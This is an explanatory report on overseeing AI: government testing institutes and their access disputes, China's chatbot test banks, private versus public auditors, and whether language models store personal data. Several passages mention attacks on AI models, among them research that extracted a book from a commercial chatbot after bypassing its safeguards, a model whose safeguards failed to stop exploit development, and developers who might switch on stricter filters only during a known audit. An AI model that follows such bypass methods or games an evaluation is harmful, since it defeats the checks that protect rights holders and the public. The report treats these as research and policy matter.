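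Laboratories have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system would help attackers, and published test questions end up in training data. Neither reason applies to a summary score. Budd, a Republican, argued that the reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. Without such reports, buyers may see only the companies' account of their models, as doctors did with antidepressants.

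The pause was only partial. The GLM-5.2 report is dated July, and in the same month the centre and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. In October the company Scale released chemistry tests developed under a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In November NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring how much AI helps people do something harmful.

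The Action Plan had told the centre to study propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that the centre had stopped publishing its findings on this. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on the subject, and it includes American models only for comparison.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The claim comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that politics will influence decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the centre may change or play down its findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that it has altered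 a result, but officials have already decided which results the public sees, and that alone can mislead people.

Supporters of the arrangement reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money (its budget is about an eighth of the UK institute's). They have a point about attention, because even an independent laboratory protects no one if nobody consults it, and no law requires the government or the companies to listen to the centre. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but the decision came out of a contest between the president's advisers, and the test results had little effect on it.

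These two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The centre could brief the White House as often as the president likes and still publish its results on a fixed schedule, under rules on who may delay a report and for how long. An informal reporting line has no such rules, so outsiders can't tell advice from instructions. A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's duties into law, which would at least make the centre harder for an administration to sideline.

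### Seventeen days without access

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A model that is good at finding security flaws could find them in government computers, so there is some value in the US government testing it first. It is less clear how giving the model to British government testers would add much to the danger.

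Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute probably went without some models for longer. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted two occasions within a month when Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

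If the institute had the 30 days before release that the American order allows, losing even 17 days would have taken up more than half of them. The institute can usually test a model after release through a customer account, but by then it is too late to warn the company, and the filters are switched on. It couldn't do this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations.

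The companies broke no law by withholding their models, and the institute had no legal way to object. Voluntary access had worked for nearly three years because developers benefit from free expert testing, and the quick reversal suggests that they and both governments still saw some benefit in it. But voluntary access depends on the goodwill of both the developer and its home government. A British law could require access to models on sale in Britain, as EU law does for the European market. Such a law would be much less useful for a model that a company sells only in the United States.

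### China's question banks

China requires testing before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to carry out a security assessment of any chatbot capable of influencing opinion and register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. The current standard for the assessment, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but officials use it to judge applications.

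The company must build three banks of test questions. The main one contains at least 2,000 questions on 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. The company tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample. The third has at least 500 questions on sensitive subjects that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5%. Without the third bank, a company could pass the second with a chatbot that refused everything.

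A sample of 1,000 is large enough to apply the 90% rule quite precisely. A model whose answers are acceptable 88% of the time has only about a 3% chance of passing, while one at 92% has a 99% chance. But the rule is lenient, since a model at 92% would give 80,000 unacceptable answers to a million such questions.

The larger weakness is that the company writes the questions, runs the tests and can train its model on the questions. To compensate, officials question the model themselves before they register the service, as the Financial Times described in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024). Their questioning is validation because the company doesn't control what they ask.

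Many of the questions test political obedience. The standard's first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", so a Chinese company has to train its model to behave in some ways that the American centre counts as defects. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. Preparing the model for a test in Chinese would likely produce this gap, but Chinese training data could too.

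Compulsory testing reaches every company that wants to register a public chatbot, including those that would never volunteer. But the 31 risks mostly concern what a chatbot says and don't include helping someone break into a computer network, so a model could pass all three tests and still do that. When the British and American laboratories examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits and carry out cyberattacks.

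## Private auditors: a field experiment and the first AI audit rules

A government that can't test every machine learning system itself can ask companies to hire outside auditors. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, as it does for its financial accounts, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. The best evidence of how much this conflict of interest matters comes from an experiment on factory pollution in western India. New York City has since tried private auditing on hiring software, and six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors.

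### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered the factories most likely to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired a certified private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state's pollution board. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

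*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one cost around 40,000 to carry out at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

The four economists worked with the pollution board to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for new rules and left the rest under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid that auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors'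 pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the old rules, where the auditors weren't expecting it. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Day-to-day variation in emissions can't explain this cluster. The auditors even reported some very clean plants as dirtier than they were, probably because writing down a plausible number was cheaper than measuring.

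Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit at plants under the old rules was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the colleges' measurements. At plants under the new rules, the gap was about 5 points, a drop of roughly 80% in false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

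About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be chance. The way the board punished plants probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The dirtiest plants therefore had the most to fear from an honest auditor, and they made nearly all the reductions.

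The size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. The pollution estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it, to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine because the same plants had a history of violations.

The researchers also can't say which part of the reform caused its effects, because they introduced it as a package. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Their argument for combining the parts is persuasive. Without repeat measurements, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the numbers, and if plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency will still win an auditor work. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer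 period the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### What would carry over to AI

An agency could assign auditors to AI companies and pay the auditors from a central fund, since neither step depends on what the auditor measures. Repeating the measurements would be easier than it was at the factories in one respect, because a second tester can put the same questions to a saved copy of the same model. When the colleges returned to the factories, emissions had changed since the auditor's visit.

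Random checks deter cheating better when an auditor has many clients. If each report has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has only about an 11% chance of avoiding every check. An auditor whose only client is one AI company would have an 80% chance of avoiding a check. But there are so few leading AI developers that an agency could repeat part of every audit.

Other features of the experiment have no close equivalent in AI audits. The auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants with the same equipment and compared their readings with a legal limit. Two competent, honest testers of a chatbot may get different results because they choose different tasks or give the model different tools. An accuracy bonus could work for an error rate on a fixed set of questions, but not for a judgement about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, because nobody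 has the correct answer to compare it with.

Random assignment also requires auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and their auditors needed only one day per visit to take the samples. But an auditor may need months to understand how an AI company trains and tests its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases, so that clients still don't choose their auditors and auditors don't have to start again each year.

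Gujarat's plants knew the date of the auditor's visit under both systems and could run their cleaning equipment that day. An AI company that knows when an audit will take place could likewise switch on stricter filters. Auditors could address this by returning unannounced, as the colleges did. But more honest reports changed the plants' behaviour only because the board could close plants, and mainly at those that expected it to do so. An AI audit sent to a body without such powers might change very little, even if it is accurate.

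### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). It covers software that screens people for jobs or promotions in the city, for example by ranking their CVs. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

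The audit has to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The auditor works out each group's selection rate, the share of its members whom the tool selects, and divides it by the highest selection rate of any group. The result is the group's impact ratio. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

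Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 300 men and 180 women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% for men and 22.5% for women, so the women's impact ratio is 22.5/30, or 0.75. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

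A ratio from a small group is unreliable. If only 40 women had applied and nine had got an interview, their ratio would also be 0.75, but one more success would have raised it to 0.83. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good employees. Software that chose candidates at random would get close to 1 for every group, given enough applicants. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, although a hiring tool can discriminate on those grounds too.

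This is about as simple as AI auditing gets, because the law specifies the formula and anyone with the applicants' records can repeat the calculation. If private auditing fails here, the formula is unlikely to be the cause.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, fewer than 5%. They couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law, because an employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the way it uses one.

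Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers have a lot of room to decide whether the law applies to them. It applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the tool's output is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview can argue that it needs no audit.

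This also makes the published results hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Either most hiring tools treat the groups similarly, or employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them. Readers of medical journals had the same difficulty with published trials of antidepressants, but the US drug regulator had a complete list of the trials, while New York has no list of employers that use these tools.

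The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints to find violations. The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

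The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and, in its December 2025 audit, reported at least 17 potential problems. One company can have several, so the count doesn't show how many companies broke the law, and the department could dispute some of the problems, since the office called them only "potential". But both reviews started from the same public documents, so a lack of access doesn't explain why the department found fewer. The department's staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

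To catch an auditor who had invented the figures, someone would have to repeat the calculation with the applicants' records, as the Gujarat colleges repeated the pollution readings. A complaint hotline or a careful reading of the published summary wouldn't be enough. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The interviews and demonstrations would help establish which employers the law covers, but not whether the auditors' calculations are correct.

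The law gives employers a reason to cooperate once the city finds them, since fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers, suggests they consider a "privileged" review of their existing audits by outside lawyers. Such a review could help employers find and correct mistakes, but legal privilege normally lets them keep the findings from the regulator.

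### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments on AI safety. Each company agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have its board oversee the results. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement a start and said the layers of auditing were a way to give the public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

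The accord gave no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

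The deadline for hiring an auditor falls, awkwardly, a month before the deadline for having any standards for the auditor to apply. Those standards will be the company's own, whereas a financial auditor compares a company's accounts with rules that somebody else wrote. An auditor under the accord could therefore truthfully report that a company meets all its standards even if they are weak.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the audits, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then judge them. It could also accept a narrow brief that leaves out the main risks and issue a favourable report. Customers might then mistake that report for approval of the whole system. The EU, by contrast, requires the Commission to consider an outside expert's recent contracts with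 AI companies before appointing that expert.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from a rule that favoured accredited auditors, but her description of the gap is accurate. She proposes public methods, disclosure of business ties, minimum qualifications and independent reviews of the auditors' work. Gujarat's auditors already had to meet technical qualifications, renew their certification and change clients every few years, but they still falsified a large share of their readings. Of her proposals, independent review comes closest to what worked there, provided that the reviewers repeat some of the tests and don't just read the auditor's files.

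### Who chooses, pays and checks

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The pollution board, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat, new rules | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of readings |
| New York City | The employer | Usually the employer or the tool's vendor | The city, which reviewed 32 companies' audits |
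| White House Accord | The AI company | The AI company | The company's own board |

New York and the White House have both adopted the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Their auditors won't necessarily lie. A large audit firm has more to lose from a scandal than a small one that sells reports for a few hundred dollars, and pollution audits in one Indian state are very different from AI audits in California. But Duflo and colleagues note that even in American markets with only a few big auditors, reputation has not kept reporting reliable when regulators didn't supervise the auditors.

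Making audits compulsory wouldn't change who chooses the auditor. New York's audits are already compulsory. According to the accountancy firm EY, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, would require third-party audits of leading AI developers.

### The case for public examiners

An agency that employs its own examiners avoids the problem of auditors being paid by the companies they audit. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked at who carries out audits in nine high-risk fields, almost all of them in the United States. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where the information was sensitive, claims were expensive to verify, risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. In aviation, officials help design the checks, gather the evidence and judge it. For radio devices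 such as phones, private bodies gather and judge the evidence, and officials supervise them.

On all four counts, the most dangerous abilities of advanced AI resemble aviation more than phones. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that could affect public safety, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. They would have private firms, under public supervision, carry out tests through an ordinary interface and most audits of a company's management and security.

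The study describes how governments divide the work but doesn't measure how well each arrangement performs, so it can't show that public examiners find more faults. Aviation is an awkward model here because American officials let Boeing certify much of its own work on the 737 MAX.

Critics can also object that governments lack the staff and that politicians may interfere. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for AI audits. The American testing centre paused its public reports in 2026 on officials' orders, which a private auditor with a duty to publish wouldn't have had to do. Supporters can answer the first objection by pointing out that an agency can select and pay private specialists instead of employing all the auditors itself. The second is harder to answer, because a law fixing when an agency must publish its results would help only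 if the politicians in charge obeyed it.

### The case for private auditors

Private firms can add staff quickly, pay market salaries and work for many companies at once. They have also long checked financial accounts and computer security. Desai mentions a new service from the American accountants' association AICPA and the AI certification company AIUC, which combines a standard examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents. Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter, which suits products that change too often for a yearly audit to keep up.

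The main objection to private auditors comes from the Gujarat experiment, and the usual reply is to supervise the auditors. After a series of accounting scandals, the US Congress set up a body in 2002 that decides who may audit listed companies, investigates bad audits and imposes fines. But the companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

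Private auditors don't have to be chosen by the companies they audit. The auditors under Gujarat's new rules were private firms, many of them the same ones that had misreported under the old rules. An agency regulating AI could pick a firm from an approved list, pay it from a fee charged to developers, and have a second firm repeat some of the tests. Audits would cost more, and companies would lose some control over who sees their secrets. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for AI, where the benefit would depend on disasters that may never happen.

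### An industry body like FINRA

A third proposal would have the industry fund a single examiner. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, and the SEC supervises it. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for advanced AI. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations. The accord that followed in September left each company to hire its own auditor.

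Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would submit new models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to sell a model in the United States. The body could pay technical experts more than a government can, and companies could not choose a more lenient examiner.

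The obvious objection is that the companies would still be paying. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose writers include former AI chiefs from the National Security Agency and NIST, compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the agencies gave many bad bonds high ratings. Defenders of the FINRA model reply that FINRA's rules require its board to have more public members than industry members. According to the article, this only partly answers the objection, because public members can have conflicts of interest too.

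Pooling developers' fees in a single body like FINRA removes one pressure on auditors, because a developer couldn't take its next model to a competitor the way a bank could take its next bond to another rating agency. The FDA's fees work this way, since a drug company that dislikes a decision has nowhere else to apply. The Gujarat experiment supports this only indirectly, because its central fund held money the researchers had raised for the study. It didn't test what happens when the factories pay into the fund together.

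The number of members may matter more than the makeup of the board. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and could lose almost any one of them with little effect. An AI body might have six large members, and if they paid equal shares, losing one would cut its budget by a sixth. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but under the proposal membership would be voluntary at first, and a developer that expected a bad result could leave during that period.

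The Council on Foreign Relations writers would split the funding by task. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested", while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. This would keep developers from using their funding to weaken the standards. It wouldn't give the body a right to examine models; companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. The writers also warn that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies. A public examiner with the same access would be just as attractive a target, so either arrangement would need strong security.

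## A disputed official statement: whether language models store personal data

Authorities also make technical claims, and companies act on them. In July 2024 the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg published a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, which concluded that large language models store no personal data. If that were true, people couldn't ask a company to delete their data from a model. Researchers had already got language models to reproduce training text word for word, including names and phone numbers. Five months later the EU's data protection authorities jointly adopted a different view.

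### From word fragments to deletion rights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis to process such data. On request, it must also show people their data, correct mistakes in it, and often delete it.

Hamburg's argument starts from how a language model handles text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word. In the authority's example, the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. The model has no entry for Mia Müller and has learned only that, in some contexts, "Mü" is more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he", which would make *Mühe* ("effort"). The authority described such relations as general patterns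 of language and wrote that training removes the references to specific people.

It then compared tokens with the kinds of information the EU's Court of Justice had treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these can lead to a particular person, but the authority argued that a fragment like "Mü" can't, and neither can the numbers that relate it to other fragments.

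The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but it doubted that this proved that models store personal data in the legal sense. A model's output can match a training text by coincidence. Extraction also takes skill, and checking the result takes access to the training data. Under the Court's case law, a means of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and doesn't require disproportionate effort, and the authority thought extraction might fail both tests. One research team estimated that its attack cost $200. The authority replied that this covered only the queries, not the researchers' time, their expertise or the comparison with nine terabytes of data.

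The statement drew three legal conclusions. First, the GDPR does not apply to a language model stored on a company's server. Second, people's rights to see, correct and delete their data cover a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not the model inside it. Third, if a developer breaks the law by training a model on personal data, another company can still lawfully use that model.

Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in October 2023. It compared a model to a statistical report, which isn't personal data if it contains only aggregated results. The comparison fails if the model also stores information about individuals, like a report on average incomes that includes one person's salary.

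### Stored or invented?

A file made up of letters can contain information about Mia Müller even though no single letter does. The Swiss law firm Vischer made this kind of objection within days of the statement, in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024). It pointed out that an image file of a scanned CV contains only numbers describing pixels, yet nobody doubts that it holds personal data. Its example for language models was Donald Trump's date of birth, which OpenAI's GPT-4o gave reliably in answer to a plain question, with no attack and no web search.

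The Hamburg paper focused on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens and their relations. But a model also has many later layers that combine information from a whole passage, which allows it to connect a full name with a date. In Llama 3 70B, a version of the model the authority used to illustrate size, the table of token embeddings accounts for only about 1.5% of the weights.

The authority was right that a correct date in the output doesn't prove that the model stored it. Vischer suggests asking the same question in different words and with different amounts of randomness in the model's choice of tokens. If the answer stays the same, the model has probably learned it, whereas an answer that keeps changing fills a gap in what the model learned. When Vischer tried this with the date of birth of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, GPT-4o seemed to have learned the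 month and year but not the day, which it made up.

### Measuring memorisation

Memorisation is a model's capacity to reproduce parts of its training data. To measure it, researchers give a model the start of a training passage and calculate the probability that it will reproduce the rest word for word. They record the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, add that token to the text and repeat. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole continuation, so researchers don't have to wait for the model to produce it.

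Suppose the continuation is 50 tokens long. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.98, the chance that it produces the whole passage is 0.98^50, or about 36%. At 0.90 per token, the chance is about 0.5%, and someone would need about 200 attempts on average to get the passage once. At 0.50, it is less than one in a trillion. Even a result of 0.5% is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, unless the passage is very predictable, like a standard legal notice. Researchers can check whether predictability explains the result by testing the model on similar text that was not in its training data.

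A. Feder Cooper and colleagues applied this method to books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the researchers could calculate the probabilities directly. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would generate the remaining 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was above 50%, which requires an average of about 98.6% per token.

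By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book, while Llama 1 65B, an older model of similar size, had memorised 4.4%. Most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was one of the writers who sued Meta over its training data. An expert in that case couldn't get any Llama model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). In a later version of their study, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B just the opening of the Harry Potter book and got nearly the whole book back.

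Commercial models have filters and safety training that might prevent this. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four such models. They recovered about 96% of the same book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and about 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without needing to bypass any. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

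These results don't measure how many people's details a model holds. Models memorise repeated text far more often, and the web contains many copies of Harry Potter, while most people's addresses appear on few pages or none. But the $200 attack, which Milad Nasr and colleagues carried out on ChatGPT in 2023, did produce personal details from the training data in about 17% of the outputs they checked. In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025), Nolte, Finck and Meding cite estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word. The range is wide partly because models, training data and tests differ.

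Developers can build a model that comes close to Hamburg's description. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy. This method adds random noise during training to limit how much any one piece of training text can affect the weights. Google gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from training documents and found no detectable memorisation of the next 50. But Google estimated that models trained this way were about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier.

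### What Opinion 28/2024 requires

In September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit, for a common position on whether a model trained on personal data is always free of such data after training. The request came at the end of a dispute about X's use of Europeans' posts to train its chatbot Grok, so the Hamburg paper wasn't the only reason for it.

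The EDPB concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, because the data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. Authorities therefore have to decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data directly from it, or of getting the data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, must be insignificant for every person in the training data, given all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

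The opinion also changes what happens when a developer has trained a model unlawfully:

| Situation | Hamburg, July 2024 | EDPB, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer uses its own model, which still contains personal data | Not possible, since models contain none | The authority decides case by case whether the unlawful training affects later use |
| Another company uses such a model | The unlawful training doesn't affect that company | The company should have checked how the developer trained the model |
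| The model is demonstrably anonymous | True of every language model | The unlawful training doesn't affect later use |

A company that relied on the Hamburg paper when it bought a model might therefore have skipped a check that the board expects. The opinion doesn't bind companies directly, but national authorities must take close account of it.

In *Unboxing the EDPB's Opinion on AI Models* (2024), the law firm Gibson Dunn welcomed the board's refusal to treat every model trained on personal data as personal data, but said the standard for anonymity was high and the wording left a lot of room for interpretation. It also noted that the board seems to count unlawful means of extraction, while Hamburg counted only lawful ones. This matters a lot for open-weight models, because their developers can't control who downloads them.

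### The evidence an authority would need

Under the opinion, the company must show that its model is anonymous. If an authority can't confirm this from the company's documents and other evidence, it can conclude that the company has failed its legal duty to demonstrate compliance. American consumer law puts a similar burden on advertisers such as Workado.

The board suggests that authorities look at where the training data came from, what the company did to remove personal data, and whether it used methods such as differential privacy. They should also ask who tested the model, when, and against which attacks. A successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. Authorities may accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one that anyone can download.

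Most of this evidence comes from the company. To check the claim independently, an authority would need the training data so that it knows whose details to look for. It would also need at least the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. It would switch off web search, because a chatbot that finds an address online hasn't necessarily stored it. It could test whether the model assigns a higher probability to a person's real phone number than to invented ones. If a model gets the last seven digits of a number right in one attempt out of five, luck is not a plausible explanation, since a random guess would succeed once in ten million.

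A failed attempt to extract personal data would prove much less than a successful one. Suppose the training data mention 100 million people, and an authority tries to extract the details of 3,000 of them, chosen at random, without success. By the 3/n rule, it can be 95% confident that the method would work for fewer than about 0.1% of the people mentioned, but that could still be nearly 100,000 people. How a company trained its model therefore matters a great deal, and a claim of anonymity is far more credible for a model like VaultGemma than for one that has only withstood some attacks.

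No European authority appears to have published a test of a leading chatbot's model against the board's standard. France's authority, the CNIL, began a project in 2025 with the national cybersecurity agency and other partners to build software for such tests. Roccia's *The stakes of data memorization in AI models* describes a public consultation that Germany's federal data protection commissioner held that summer. The commissioner asked how to estimate how much personal data a model contains, how to find out whether it holds a particular person's data, and how that person could get the data corrected or deleted. The commissioner had already stated that complete anonymisation of AI models is "generally not reliably possible", so two German authorities had publicly taken nearly opposite positions.

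The board's opinion left much of the practical work for later. In April 2025, the board listed its next work on AI as guidelines on web scraping and on how data protection law fits with the AI Act (EDPB, 2025).

### Munich and London

Courts face a similar technical question in copyright cases, because storing a protected work without permission can be infringement. In November 2025, two courts gave seemingly opposite answers within a week.

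The German music rights society GEMA sued two OpenAI companies in Munich because ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued, much as the Hamburg authority had, that its models don't store specific training data but reflect patterns learned from all of it. The court compared the lyrics with the outputs and ruled out coincidence because the texts were long and complex. It found that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models, which was enough to count as copying. According to Taylor Wessing, the court thought it didn't need to decide how memorisation works in detail. The court also held that the EU copyright exception for text and data mining doesn't cover memorised lyrics, because memorising a whole text goes beyond analysing it.

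In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and it also dropped its copyright claims about outputs. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge decided that it wasn't, because an article that has never contained a copy can't be an infringing copy. She called the weights "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in Wiggin, 2025).

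The judge also accepted expert evidence that the weights take up 3.44 gigabytes, while the training images take up about 220 terabytes, roughly 64,000 times as much. The weights are therefore too small to hold all the images, but they could hold some, since 3.44 gigabytes is enough for tens of thousands of compressed pictures. The judge accepted that image models can memorise some material, such as watermarks that appear very often, but nobody had shown her a memorised picture from the works in the case.

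The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. GEMA proved that the models could reproduce its lyrics. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying. As William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains, Getty did not argue that the model stores its pictures. A British court that saw the Munich evidence might well find that a model contained a copy, and the Munich court might have rejected Getty's case for lack of proof.

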